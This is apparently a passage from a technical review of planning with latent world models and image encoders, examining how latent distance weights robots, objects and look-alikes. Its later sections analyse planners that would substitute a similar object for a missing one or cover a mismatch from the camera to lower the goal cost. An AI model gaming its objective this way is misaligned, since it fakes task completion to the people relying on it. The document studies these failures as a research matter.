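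The shortest chains often jumped between recordings, and a typical jump moved the block by 22 pixels without a recorded push. The researchers therefore counted each jump as three recorded steps. With this change and targets only two steps ahead, success rose to 71 percent. Bringing the target closer without counting jumps this way left success at 30 percent. In a task where a simulated arm had to move a cube, success rose only from 19 to 39 percent, partly because the arm often failed to touch the cube.

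### When the object outweighs the robot

Sakib and colleagues attribute LeWorldModel's trouble on Push-T to the same imbalance, in which the moving pusher dominates the changes in the image. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the same encoder on the same task and found nearly the opposite. They re-rendered each of 4,000 recorded scenes with one thing changed. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for the pusher. The median distance between embeddings of unrelated scenes was 19.7.

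Copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another produced 99 percent of the mean squared distance between the two scenes. Copying only the pusher's position produced 44 percent.

These percentages translate directly into planning costs when one scene is the goal and an unrelated scene is the start. If the robot brings only the pusher to its pictured position, on average 99 percent of the cost remains, compared with 44 percent if it brings only the block to its pictured pose. Moving only the pusher therefore barely lowers the cost, whereas in Meta-World the arm accounted for most of the distance. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the effects of block and pusher overlap in a single embedding.

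Part of the disagreement comes from the relative sizes of the robot and the object. In Meta-World the robot fills half the picture and the object is often small, while in Push-T the robot is a small disc and the block is larger. The encoders also differ. LeWorldModel learned its embedding from Push-T recordings, while the encoders in the Meta-World test were trained on general collections of images or video. The choice of measurement scale does not explain the disagreement. When Bhosikar and colleagues measured the movements of the block and the pusher against the task's success tolerances, as Sakib and colleagues did for the object, the block still counted three to four times as much as the pusher.

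The two studies can also both be right about Push-T because the embedding distance stops growing once the block is far enough from its target. In an image 224 pixels wide, a block 16 pixels out of place already produces 59 percent of the distance between unrelated scenes, and one 32 pixels out of place produces 88 percent. The block therefore accounts for most of the distance between two scenes, but when it is far from its target, a push of a few pixels hardly changes the embedding distance. Small effects of the pusher's position can then decide which plan scores best.

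Both sets of measurements suggest that saturation explains the failures on Push-T better than a dominant pusher does. Sakib and colleagues found that latent distance correctly ranked two states by how far the block was from its goal 80 percent of the time near the goal, but 50 percent of the time at middle distances, which is no better than guessing. Bhosikar and colleagues ranked pairs of scenes by latent distance and by true difference in state. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.41 among the closest 5 percent of pairs and 0.11 among the rest.

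How far each object moves also matters. Within one short plan, the pusher can cross much of the arena, but the block moves only while the pusher is touching it. At 0.28 per pixel, moving the pusher 15 pixels shifts the embedding by about 4.2, while at 0.82 per pixel, moving the block 4 pixels shifts it by about 3.3. The encoder is more sensitive to the block per pixel, but the pusher has the larger effect once it travels about three times as far. If the pusher never touches the block during a random action sequence, only the pusher's motion changes the embedding.

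### Information that hardly moves the distance

In Meta-World, a linear readout could find the object even though the distance gave it little weight. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. They define the metric leverage of a direction in the embedding as its average contribution to the squared distance between two randomly chosen images. A direction with variance λ has leverage 2λ. A readout can amplify a weak signal, but a fixed distance uses the signal at its original strength.

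Their proof uses an embedding with two parts. One part varies with a standard deviation of 1 and has nothing to do with the task. The other holds the exact state of the task, shrunk by a factor α. Dividing by α recovers the state perfectly, whatever α is. But if both parts have the same number of dimensions, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared state distance is

1 / √(1 + 1/α⁴)

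This is about 0.24 with α = 0.5 and about 0.01 with α = 0.1. In the second case, the embedding contains all the information needed for planning, but the distance is almost unrelated to the task.

Hu, Dubost and colleagues compared latent distances with differences in the state that matters for the task, using held-out images from five simulated tasks. The rank correlation for LeWorldModel was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on the cube task, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. They infer that the state barely influences LeWorldModel's latent distances. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced the 0.13 but attribute it mainly to saturation, meaning that most random pairs of scenes are so far apart that their latent distances are nearly equal. The swap test supports this explanation for Push-T, but Bhosikar and colleagues did not run it on the cube task.

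SCALE, the fix proposed by Hu, Dubost and colleagues, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training that rewards correlation between latent distances and state distances. The simulator supplies the true states, which are needed only during training. Average success rose in all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one search method and 0.3 to 11.7 with another. As a control, the researchers trained a version to make the state easy to decode, without constraining the latent distances. It did worse than SCALE in four of the five tasks. But a well-aligned distance does not guarantee success. On Push-T, DINO-WM had a better correlation than LeWorldModel but succeeded less often, 52 percent against 64, and its prediction errors were about eight times as large.

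One decision in the cube task shows that a badly weighted distance can rank a failed outcome above a successful one. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) took a failed attempt by LeWorldModel, restored the simulator to the moment of the decision and carried out two plans from the planner's list of candidates. The chosen plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while the other left it 1.49 cm away, which counted as success. They then encoded images of both outcomes, and the failed one had the lower cost, 207.37 against 345.24. Because the images showed real outcomes, prediction error played no part in these costs. The paper does not establish which feature of the failed outcome lowered its cost, so the arm's pose is only a possible cause.

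A second failure did come from prediction. The encoded results ranked the plans correctly, with costs of 227.16 for the failed plan and 81.32 for the successful one, but the world model had predicted 2.87 and 55.00, which favored the failed plan. The planner uses only predicted costs, so it cannot distinguish this failure from the first. To tell them apart, someone has to carry out the rejected plan as well.

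Latent distance often ranked frames in the wrong order. For each of many frames, Zeng and colleagues drew one comparison frame from the physically closest quarter of a reference set and one from the farthest quarter. In the cube task, the far frame did not have the larger latent distance in 45.5 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50. The rate was 38 percent on Push-T and about 48 percent in both a reaching task and a two-room maze. Physical distance in the cube task included the gripper as well as the cube, so the rate does not measure errors about the cube alone. The latent distance in this test also did not depend on the length of the embeddings, whereas the planner's cost does.

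Lighting and colour can also outweigh the object. In another failed attempt, Zeng and colleagues had changed only the scene's appearance, leaving the robot, cube and goal in the same places. When they restored the original appearance for the first planning call alone, the attempt succeeded. Their remedy, PhyLatent, trains the encoder to ignore such changes and retain physical state, among other things. It raised success in the cube task from about 70 to 82 percent and lowered the rate of wrong orderings from 45.5 to 32.8 percent. Fewer wrong orderings do not always mean better planning, since one variant lowered the rate to 28.9 percent but succeeded less often.

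### Taking weight off the arm

Robots move constantly, while most objects on a table stay still until something touches them. Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026), in *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, use this difference to separate the two without labels. They rescale the embedding so that every direction varies equally, measure how much each direction changes from one recorded frame to the next, and keep the 42 slowest. The planner then computes its distance from those alone. In one world model, which works from three-dimensional points instead of pixels, a linear readout of the slow directions still recovered the cube's position with a correlation of 0.95, compared with only 0.47 for the position of the robot's hand.

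In their example, the arm has to put a cube into a drawer. One candidate plan grasps the cube, and another copies the arm's pose from the goal image but makes no progress. The ordinary latent distance is lower for the copied pose, while the slow distance is lower for the grasp. When the researchers used the ordinary distance to choose among actions proposed by an imitation network, the robot sometimes drifted toward the goal pose while trying to grasp, which made the grasp fail.

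Choosing among eight proposals with the slow distance raised success by an average of 7.2 percentage points across 15 combinations of network and task, compared with 1.3 points for the ordinary distance. Planning from scratch improved less, from 15.8 to 21.6 percent, and success did not rise in either task that required moving a cube. With DINO-WM's pretrained features, the slow distance lowered success by 8.5 points because the slow directions in those features do not separate the robot from the scene. The method also assumes that little moves unless the robot moves it, so in a room with people or changing daylight, the slow directions may represent the wrong things. Other models avoid averaging over the whole image by keeping a separate embedding for each object.

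### Places that look close across a wall

A maze has no object to neglect, but an agent can still reach a position that looks like the goal and is a long way from it. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) examined this using a ball in two rooms joined by a doorway. The researchers rendered an image of the ball at every permitted position and measured its distance from the goal image using two pretrained encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2. This distance was often a good guide near the goal, but farther away it could be low on the wrong side of the wall, where the image looked similar even though the route through the doorway was long. The images were rendered, not predicted by a world model, so world-model errors cannot be the cause.

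With the I-JEPA distance, the planner reached 21 of 25 goals in the same room and 6 of 25 in the other. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then trained a small network to adjust the embeddings before the comparison. It learned from the order of frames in the planner's successful attempts, on the assumption that later frames are usually closer to the goal. With this network, the planner reached 24 of 25 goals in the other room, and overall success rose from 54 to 98 percent. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82 to 96 percent.

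LeWorldModel's latent distance has much the same problem with walls. Singh compared pairs of positions the same true distance apart, some in one room and some on opposite sides of the wall. The latent distance was on average 4 percent lower across the wall, even though the path is longer. Singh's network for estimating the number of steps gave a value 24 percent higher across the wall. With the original planner, 26 of 37 failed attempts at distant goals ended farther from the goal than they began.

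Better encoders do not seem to extend the range over which the distance is reliable. Sakib and colleagues tested raw pixels and five learned encoders on maze images and measured how often the distance ranked two neighbouring positions correctly. The rate was between 85 and 99 percent one short move from the goal, but fell to between 50 and 65 percent for every encoder six moves away. Further training of LeWorldModel hardly changed its six-move rate. On recordings of real robots, Alrasheed and colleagues found that the range over which a world model gives reliable guidance was no greater than in simulation.

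Planners do better in mazes when they measure distance along a route through recorded images instead of in a straight line. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel's planner gets trapped in regions that wrongly appear close to the goal. It instead uses the shortest path through a network of neighbouring training images, which raised success in the two-room task from 27 to 95 percent at the farthest goals tested. But when Sakib and colleagues applied this method to Push-T with goals 150 steps away, it succeeded only 11 percent of the time. About two-thirds of the steps on its routes moved the block by more than 15 units without a continuous push. Two similar images of a maze usually show places a short walk apart, but two similar images of a table may show the block in places that no single push connects.

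### From reachable goals to missing objects

The planning tests above all used goals the robot could reach. The mazes had doorways, the Push-T goals came from recordings, and in the PhyLatent case the planner's list already included a better plan. None of the researchers removed the object. Their results show which outcomes get a low cost when the goal can be reached, so any conclusion about infeasible goals is an inference.

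Part of that inference is fairly secure because it follows from the formula. If the mug is missing and nothing else can take its place, the mismatch at the empty coaster is about the same for every plan, so it has little effect on their ranking. The planner can then improve only the arm's pose. Even an encoder that gives the mug far more weight than the arm would lead the robot to the pictured pose, as long as it registers the arm at all and the search can find the way. This is less exact with an overlapping embedding such as LeWorldModel's, but the arm would still be the main thing the robot can change.

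The encoder's weights affect whether the residual distance shows that the task is undone. In the Meta-World frames, the robot's patches carried 72 to 79 percent of the distance between start and goal. Matching the arm alone might therefore remove about three-quarters of that distance, and an alarm that goes off when more than half the starting distance remains would not be triggered. In LeWorldModel's version of Push-T, matching the pusher alone removes about 1 percent, so the same alarm would go off. Both figures come from scenes in which the object was present, and they might differ if it were missing.

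The weights also influence what the robot does when a substitute is within reach. An encoder that gives small objects little weight shrinks every term in the substitution rule, so a substitution gains little. In a short plan, the robot may then gain more by holding the pictured pose than by fetching anything. Giving objects more weight makes the robot more likely to bring the apple instead of stopping with an empty gripper over the coaster.

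Graph Anchors may not help. The method first finds the stored frame whose embedding is closest to the goal image by ordinary latent distance. If no recording shows the red mug on the coaster, that frame may show the arm in the right pose above a coaster that is empty or holds some other object. The route would then lead reliably to a look-alike. Once the robot is within a few steps of that frame, the planner aims at the goal image itself, which the robot still cannot reach.

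Removing the arm from the comparison is the most direct remedy for a copied pose. In *Know Thyself*, the software finds the robot's pixels from its joint sensors and a calibrated camera, and splits the cost into two terms:

C = λ · (distance between robot positions) + (pixel distance over the rest of the image)

With λ set to zero, the goal image need not show a robot, and holding the right pose does not lower the cost. When the mug is missing, only the objects and the background are left to match, so the empty coaster makes up a larger share of the cost. The robot can lower that part only by putting something else on the coaster. How much this lowers the cost depends on how well the encoder distinguishes the substitute from the mug.

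## Putting a look-alike object in the missing object's place

When another object is within reach, the planner's choice depends largely on how much the embedding changes if that object replaces the missing one. In the mug example, the apple scored better than the blue mug only because the invented weights penalized a wrong colour more than a wrong shape. Real encoders get their weights from training, which tends to preserve the visual differences that helped with the training task, and the common encoders were trained on quite different tasks.

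### What each kind of encoder keeps

Comparing raw pixels requires no training. The squared distance adds up the squared colour differences at every pixel, so an object counts according to its area and its contrast with whatever is behind it. Suppose the red mug covers 1,000 pixels, and write red as (1, 0, 0), blue as (0, 0, 1) and the brown of the coaster as (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). Red and brown then differ by 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36 per pixel, and red and blue differ by 2. The distance from the goal image is 360 for an empty coaster, 36 for a red apple that covers 900 of the mug's pixels, and 2,000 for a blue mug of exactly the right shape. A pixel-based planner would fetch the apple, and if there were no apple it would leave the coaster empty, even with the blue mug close by.

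An autoencoder's training usually penalizes reconstruction errors pixel by pixel, so large areas of roughly the right colour matter more than a handle or a logo. The likely substitute is again something red of about the right size.

CLIP and SigLIP are trained to pull a photograph's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so details that captions rarely mention have little influence. For example, a caption may mention a red mug but seldom identifies which one. According to *Learning to Group and Order* (2026), object category, scene type and style often dominate CLIP similarity, while DINO features tend to capture visual structure and local appearance.

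*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by searching a large image collection for pairs that CLIP scored above 0.8 and DINO below 0.5, or the reverse. The pairs that CLIP scored highly showed the same type of object or shared printed text, even when their visual styles differed. DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes. A planner that uses CLIP should therefore prefer a blue mug to a red apple, and it might also favour an object with the right words printed on it.

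It may also matter which layer the embedding comes from. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) compared layers inside CLIP and found mostly colours and simple patterns in the early layers, objects in the middle ones and whole scenes near the end. Using an early layer might favour the apple again. With the final layer, one small object on a large table may barely affect the embedding.

DINOv2 learns without captions. One copy of the network receives a crop of a photograph and learns to reproduce a second copy's output for a different crop of the same photograph. Anything the crops share can help, including the kind of object, its parts, material and colours. An encoder of this type should penalize both the apple and the blue mug, but a second red mug would differ from the first only in small details. *Data or Language Supervision* also found DINO less sensitive than CLIP to changes in orientation. If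 DINOv2 shares this trait, it may penalize a mug lying on its side only slightly.

V-JEPA 2's developers hid parts of each video clip and trained the network to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Shape, position and motion help with these predictions, but a fine surface pattern doesn't help if nothing else in the clip reveals it. V-JEPA 2 might therefore confuse a can of the right size with the mug. This is the least certain of these derivations because none of the identity tests below includes V-JEPA 2. Alrasheed and colleagues compared it with DINOv2 and three other encoders, but they measured how far ahead each could guide a planner, not which objects it confuses.

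### Encoders that have seen only one environment

LeWorldModel's encoder learns only from recordings of its own task. If every mug in the recordings was red, representing colour would not help it predict, so it might encode a blue mug much like the missing red one. This fits the earlier finding that LeWorldModel reacted only weakly when an object abruptly changed colour.

Such an encoder can also miss the object that matters most. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with a white ball that bounced around on its own and a red ball that moved only when the agent pushed it. After training, the latent distance between two images rose with the difference in the white ball's position (a rank correlation of 0.42) but was unrelated to the difference in the red ball's (−0.01). When the agent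 had to bring the red ball to a target four steps away, it succeeded in 1.1 percent of trials. The embeddings had not collapsed, since they varied from image to image, but they tracked the white ball instead of the red one.

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a scene in which the encoder discarded nearly all the information. In their simulated benchmark, SLIM, a small disc pushes one of several small objects to a coloured zone. Because the disc rarely hits anything, random actions change only 0.37 percent of the image per step, compared with 0.64 percent on Push-T. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. A network trained to locate the disc from the embedding missed by 163 pixels on average, about the same as always guessing the mean position.

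An encoder like this has no basis for preferring one object to another. It registers almost no mismatch when a substitute fills the gap, but also almost none when the gap is left empty, so the planner gains nothing by filling it. Strohm and colleagues added a training term that requires the action to be recoverable from two successive embeddings. Success rose to 35 percent overall, and the disc and the objects became easy to locate. With the improved encoder, the robot can match more of a goal image, presumably including by moving a wrong object into place.

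### Recognizing a kind of object and recognizing one object

Most tests of encoders measure how well they identify the kind of thing an image shows, and the leading families score nearly the same. *DINOv3* (2025) reports average accuracy on twelve datasets, including cars, aircraft, flowers and birds, for a simple classifier trained on each encoder's frozen features. SigLIP reached 93.7 percent, DINOv3 93.0, a large CLIP variant 92.9 and DINOv2 92.6. When a mug is missing, however, the planner needs the distance between the features of two particular mugs, and a classifier may label both correctly even when that distance is tiny.

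*Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) measured recognition of individual objects with 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław. Many of the statues belong to themed series and look alike. Kargın compared each photograph's frozen embedding with those of all the others and checked whether the closest one showed the same statue. In a second version, the comparison left out every other photograph by the same photographer.

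In a third version, which resembles the case of the missing mug, Kargın removed all the other photographs of the statue, leaving no correct match, and ran the same search. It still returned the most similar statue available, just as a planner returns its best available outcome. Kargın then set a similarity threshold that 90 percent of photographs passed when their statue was present, and counted how many passed when it was absent.

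| Encoder | Right statue first (%) | Same, other photographers only (%) | Accepted although the statue was absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4 | 85.2 | 21.6 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 43.8 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 54.1 | 67.4 |

With CLIP, two-thirds of the absent statues had a stand-in similar enough to pass, compared with about a fifth with DINOv3. This ranking fits the derivations above, because the encoders trained with captions were worse at telling individual objects apart. But caption training cannot be the whole reason, since SigLIP 2 came close to DINOv2 in the first test, and a version of CLIP with smaller image patches closed about half of CLIP's gap to SigLIP 2.

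Part of the drop in the second column comes from having fewer photographs to compare with. To separate this effect, Kargın removed the same number of photographs at random, and attributed 13.2 points of CLIP's drop and 2.6 points of DINOv2's to the change of photographer. CLIP's embedding evidently reflects how someone took a picture as well as what is in it. If a goal image comes from a user's phone, differences between how it and the robot's view were taken might therefore affect the comparison more than a swapped mug would.

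Encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image did far worse. MAE, which predicts the missing pixels, found the right statue in 46.8 percent of cases, and I-JEPA, which predicts missing embeddings much as V-JEPA 2 does, did so in 55.6 percent. Kargın averaged their patch features into one embedding, which may explain much of their low scores. A planner that compares images patch by patch would avoid this averaging, so the scores are only weak evidence about V-JEPA 2.

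Only 14 percent of DINOv2's mistakes confused two statues from the same group of look-alikes. In some of the others, the statue was small and the background took up most of the picture. A fixed robot camera partly removes this problem because the background is the same in the goal image and the outcome. But if the planner uses a single embedding for the whole image, the shared background also makes every outcome, including the wrong ones, look more like the goal.

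### Image pairs that an encoder confuses

Researchers have also collected image pairs to test for visual differences that CLIP misses. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a benchmark of pairs whose images are close together in CLIP's embedding but far apart in DINOv2's. The benchmark has fifteen pairs for each of nine kinds of difference, including colour, the number of objects, orientation and the presence of a specific feature. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), a standard CLIP model got 12.6 percent of the pairs right, including three of the fifteen colour pairs and none of the fifteen that tested for the presence of a specific feature. Further training to align CLIP's embeddings with DINOv2's raised the average only to 15.6 percent.

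The collectors chose these pairs because CLIP confuses them, so the scores show that such confusions exist but give little indication of how common they are. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that CLIP often has difficulty distinguishing real objects from their look-alikes, which suggests that a convincing toy could take the real object's place.

DINOv2 does no better when the camera moves. *Same Space or Not* (2026) uses sets of four views of one scene, one of which contradicts the other three. For each of 17 vision encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2 models, the view least similar to the rest counted as the encoder's answer. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The encoders were right in 17 to 22 percent of all cases, and in only 5 to 10 percent of those labelled "swap". People scored 97 percent. On items labelled "delete", the four CLIP and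 standard vision-transformer encoders with published breakdowns scored 26 to 30 percent, barely better than guessing.

These scores are low because changing the camera angle alters the embedding more than changing the scene's contents does. A robot that compares views from one fixed camera has less of this problem. But if someone takes the goal photograph from another angle, an empty coaster or a different mug may barely affect the comparison.

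### An early reward for similar objects

The use of embedding similarity to decide whether a robot has the right object is older than today's latent planners. Jang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Grasp2Vec*, had robot arms pick objects out of a bin and took three pictures each time, of the bin before the grasp, the bin afterwards and the object in the gripper. They trained two networks, φₛ for scenes and φₒ for single objects, so that

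φₛ(before) − φₛ(after) ≈ φₒ(object)

Training also pushed the difference away from the embeddings of objects picked up in other grasps. No one had to label anything, because the robot could detect whether it was holding something and the subtraction identified what had left the bin.

Jang and colleagues then trained a robot to fetch a requested object, using as the reward the cosine similarity of φₒ(g) and φₒ(o), where g is a picture of the requested object and o is a picture of what the robot picked up. They tested this in simulation with scans of mugs, bottles, cups and bowls, with up to six objects in a bin. The table gives the percentage of grasps that picked up the requested object.

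| Reward for training | Objects seen in training | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| none for the right object, any grasp counts | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| relabelling only | 50.4 | 41.1 |
| relabelling plus autoencoder similarity | 18.7 | 20.9 |
| relabelling plus Grasp2Vec similarity | 80.1 | 53.9 |
| true object labels from the simulator | 83.9 | 43.7 |

Relabelling treats whatever the robot picked up as the object it was asked for, and this alone more than doubled success. Adding similarity from an autoencoder erased the gain, which supports the idea that reconstruction preserves little information about object identity. With Grasp2Vec similarity, success on familiar objects was nearly as high as with the true labels.

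When the embedding had to locate a requested mug in a bin, it sometimes pointed to a different mug. It also confused several white objects with one another, and sometimes pointed to an object with the right colour and a similar but wrong shape. Jang and colleagues did not report which wrong objects the trained robot picked up, but these errors in finding and matching objects show which substitutes would have earned a high reward.

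The formula also rewards substitution. The networks produce only non-negative features, so the cosine similarity of two objects is never below zero, and a failed grasp earns exactly zero. Picking up a wrong object therefore never scores worse than picking up nothing, and it scores better whenever that object shares any feature with the requested one. If the requested mug were missing from the bin, the best policy under this reward would be to pick up the most similar object there.

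On real robots, Jang and colleagues used the embedding to decide whether to keep a grasped object. The software located the most likely place for the object, had the arm grasp whatever was there, and compared a picture from the wrist camera with the goal. If the similarity was below 0.7, the robot dropped the object and tried again. It fetched the right object in 80.8 percent of trials with familiar objects and 62.9 percent with new ones. The cutoff lets the robot reject poor matches, but it would still accept a look-alike mug that scored above 0.7.

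### Adding look-alikes that move

In a latent planner, similar objects can cause failures even when the right one is present. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added one to eight moving look-alikes to Two-Room, Push-T and the cube task. They cut the target out of other recordings, recoloured it and pasted it into the new images along its original path. They added balls to Two-Room and T-shaped blocks to Push-T. For the cube task, they added complete small scenes, each with its own arm and cube, in a grid beside the real one. Each look-alike had its own colour.

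The additions existed only in the images, so the simulated robot could not touch them. The experiment therefore measures how easily a planner loses track of its target, but it cannot show a robot moving the wrong object into place.

Shen and colleagues' own system, ConfigWM, uses a short phrase such as "red ball" or "orange T block" to select the relevant object.

1. The encoder receives a cluttered image and a phrase that names one object by its colour.
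2. A frozen copy of DINOv2 encodes a clean version of the same image, which shows the named object and shared context, such as the pusher and the target area, but none of the look-alikes.
3. A small network, built from three layers of the language model Llama, combines the phrase with the cluttered image's patch features and predicts the patch features of the clean version.
4. Training rewards a close match with the correct clean image and penalizes a match with others. The others include clean versions of the same cluttered image for different phrases, so the network cannot succeed by ignoring the phrase.

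The researchers then froze this encoder, compressed its output to 192 numbers and trained a LeWorldModel-type world model on them. During planning, the encoder receives the same phrase with both the current view and the goal image. The planner still minimizes the ordinary squared latent distance. Only the embeddings have changed, and ideally they leave out everything unrelated to the phrase.

The table shows each system's success rate, in percent, with no look-alikes and with eight, when it trained and planned under the same conditions. The system in the DINOv2 row uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder and no phrase, but is otherwise built like ConfigWM.

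| System | Two-Room | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 100.0 → 40.7 | 81.3 → 6.0 | 80.7 → 52.7 |
| DINOv2 | 98.0 → 52.7 | 58.7 → 4.0 | 81.3 → 53.3 |
| ConfigWM | 97.3 → 94.0 | 49.3 → 36.0 | 83.3 → 68.0 |
| random actions | 30.0 | 4.0 | 53.3 |

Across the three tasks, ConfigWM kept 83.8 percent of its clean success with eight look-alikes, while the systems without a phrase kept 42.0 percent on average. Even that lower figure overstates how well those systems coped, because random actions solve the cube task more than half the time. On Push-T and the cube task, LeWorldModel and the DINOv2 system did about as well as random actions. ConfigWM kept 95 percent of its advantage over random actions in Two-Room, 71 percent on Push-T and 49 percent in the cube task.

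On Push-T without look-alikes, ConfigWM succeeded far less often than LeWorldModel. But with even one extra block, LeWorldModel's success fell from 81.3 to 22.0 percent if it had trained on clean images, and to 4.0 percent if it had trained with the extra block. So training with look-alikes doesn't necessarily help. The extra blocks move independently of the robot's actions, and an encoder that represents them all may have less capacity for the block that matters. In Two-Room, however, training with look-alikes raised the DINOv2 system's success with one extra ball from 47.3 to 93.3 percent.

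To check that the phrase was responsible, Shen and colleagues replaced it with one naming a different object and changed nothing else. The average success rate fell from 67.8 to 31.6 percent, close to the 29.1 percent achieved by random actions.

This suggests a way to discourage substitution. If the phrase is "red mug", the encoder should leave a blue mug out of the embedding. The coaster would count as empty even with the blue mug on it, so the planner would gain nothing by fetching that mug. But in every training example, the clean image contained the named object. Shen and colleagues did not test what the encoder produces when nothing in view fits the phrase, and it might represent the closest match as though it were the red mug. A phrase that specifies only the mug's colour also cannot distinguish between two red mugs.

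Their work with real photographs doesn't settle this either. They used an image editor to add unrelated objects to pictures of household and robot tasks, then trained the encoder to suppress them. Across four large pretrained encoders, a simple classifier became 17.9 points worse at finding the added objects in the features, while the task's own objects remained almost as easy to find. But they told the image editor not to add "another instance, substitute, semantic alternative, or look-alike" of anything involved in the task, so the encoder learned to ignore a stray plant beside the mug but was never trained to ignore a second mug.

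### A decoy in the usual place

A planner could also appear to recognize the right target when it has only learned where targets usually are. Strohm and colleagues tested for this on SLIM with their repaired encoder. A small network turned the current view and a sentence stating the goal into a goal embedding, and the planner minimized the latent distance to it. In the simplest SLIM task, the disc must move to a zone of a given colour. The researchers swapped the named zone with another, so that a zone of the wrong colour lay where the target would normally be.

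In all 300 episodes, the disc finished closer to the named zone than to the decoy. It succeeded 252 times, compared with 253 without the swap. The goal embedding therefore depended on the colour in the sentence and not just on a habitual position. Another network, which used a single embedding of the image without its patches, was less reliable when the zones were swapped.

Both zones were present in these episodes, so the disc could always reach the right one. Strohm and colleagues also tried sentences that named a colour found nowhere in the scene, so the goal could not be reached. Success, still judged by the original target, fell from 24.5 to 2.5 percent across all the SLIM tasks. This drop confirms that the colour word matters, but we can't tell from it whether the robot stayed put, wandered or went to the zone with the most similar colour.

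### Objects that look exactly the same

Zhu and colleagues deliberately remove the distinction between objects that cannot be told apart in a picture. They wanted LeWorldModel's embedding to contain the positions of the balls, so they trained a small additional network to read those positions from it. When several balls are identical, a plain list of positions has to put them in an arbitrary order, and the network would be penalized for choosing a different order.

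Their solution is to add up a set of waves. Let bᵢ be the position and size of object i in the image and W a fixed set of frequencies. The network has to predict

y = Σᵢ [cos(Wᵀbᵢ), sin(Wᵀbᵢ)]

with the sum running over all the identical objects. The order of the objects makes no difference to a sum. For balls at positions 2 and 5 on a line and a single frequency of 1, the cosine part is cos 2 + cos 5 = −0.13, whichever ball is at 2. Adding the positions themselves would also ignore the order, but it would give 7 both for this pair and for balls at 3 and 4. The cosines give −1.64 for the second pair, so the two arrangements remain distinct. With enough frequencies, different arrangements almost never share the same value.

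Zhu and colleagues discard the extra network after training. With one, three and six balls moving on their own, the agent brought its own ball to a target four steps away in 92.4, 81.2 and 67.2 percent of trials. LeWorldModel without the extra training never exceeded 2.7 percent. Training requires the position of every relevant object, which the researchers took from the simulator.

An embedding trained this way represents where identical objects are but not which one is where. This is harmless if any white mug on the coaster will do. But if one of two identical mugs belongs to a colleague, the planner cannot take that into account. No encoder could tell the two mugs apart from a single picture, so the robot would have to track each mug over time. The researchers also decide which objects count as identical. If they put two slightly different mugs in the same group, the extra training would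 not teach the encoder to distinguish them, and the planner could substitute one for the other with almost no penalty.

### No direct test so far

To test object substitution directly, researchers would remove the object shown in the goal image, leave a possible substitute within reach, run a planner that minimizes ordinary latent distance, and record which object the robot moves. No published experiment appears to have done all of this.

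In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) propose a planner that might respond differently to a missing object. They object that latent distance doesn't distinguish goals that are likely under the world model from goals that are unlikely. Their cost function adds noise to the goal's embedding and measures how well a network can restore the original, given the candidate actions. Latent distance is the special case in which the noise hides the goal completely. The robot stops when the cost of doing nothing levels off, which could happen at a substitute as well as at the goal.

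A real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials from goal images with the new cost function and 60 with latent distance. All five tasks, which included reaching, pushing and picking up an object, were feasible, so these results don't show whether the arm would stay still or move a substitute if the pictured object were missing.

A test could distinguish the encoder families by offering the robot a red apple and a blue mug, both from outside the goal image's frame. A planner that compares pixels should bring the apple, and one that uses CLIP should bring the mug. The derivation does not clearly favor either object for DINOv2, so the test would also have to include a second red mug, which a DINOv2 planner should choose over both.

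## Covering or staging what the camera sees

A robot can also lower the latent distance without substituting an object, by changing only what the camera sees. It may hide a mismatch under a cloth or behind its own arm. The cover only has to look more like that part of the goal image than what it hides, even if it doesn't resemble a missing mug or any other particular object.

### When a cover lowers the distance

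Suppose the goal image shows a bare wooden table, but someone has since bolted a black toolbox to it. The robot cannot remove the toolbox, so the goal is infeasible, but it can pull a brown cloth into the frame and over the toolbox. Say the toolbox changes 12 patches and adds 10 to the squared distance at each, for a total of 120. The cloth is larger and changes 20 patches, but it looks much like the wood, so each adds only 2, for a total of 40. The planner therefore covers the toolbox. With a white cloth of the same size that adds 7 per patch, the total would be 140, so the planner would leave the toolbox in view.

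In general, let the unwanted object change m patches by u each, and let the cover change k patches by c each. As before, h is the change in cost at the place the cover leaves. If the cover hides the object completely, covering pays when

m·u > k·c + h

A large cover needs a closer match, because it also hides parts of the table that already looked right.

A robot always has its arm available as cover, but if the goal image shows the arm elsewhere, stopping it in front of an empty coaster creates a mismatch in the arm's pose. That mismatch can matter a lot, since in Meta-World the robot accounted for most of the distance between images. Covering the coaster adds less to the distance if the software leaves the robot out of the comparison, as the cost function in *Know Thyself* does. If the software simply drops the robot's pixels from the sum, it also drops any mismatch behind the arm.

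### Blocking the whole lens

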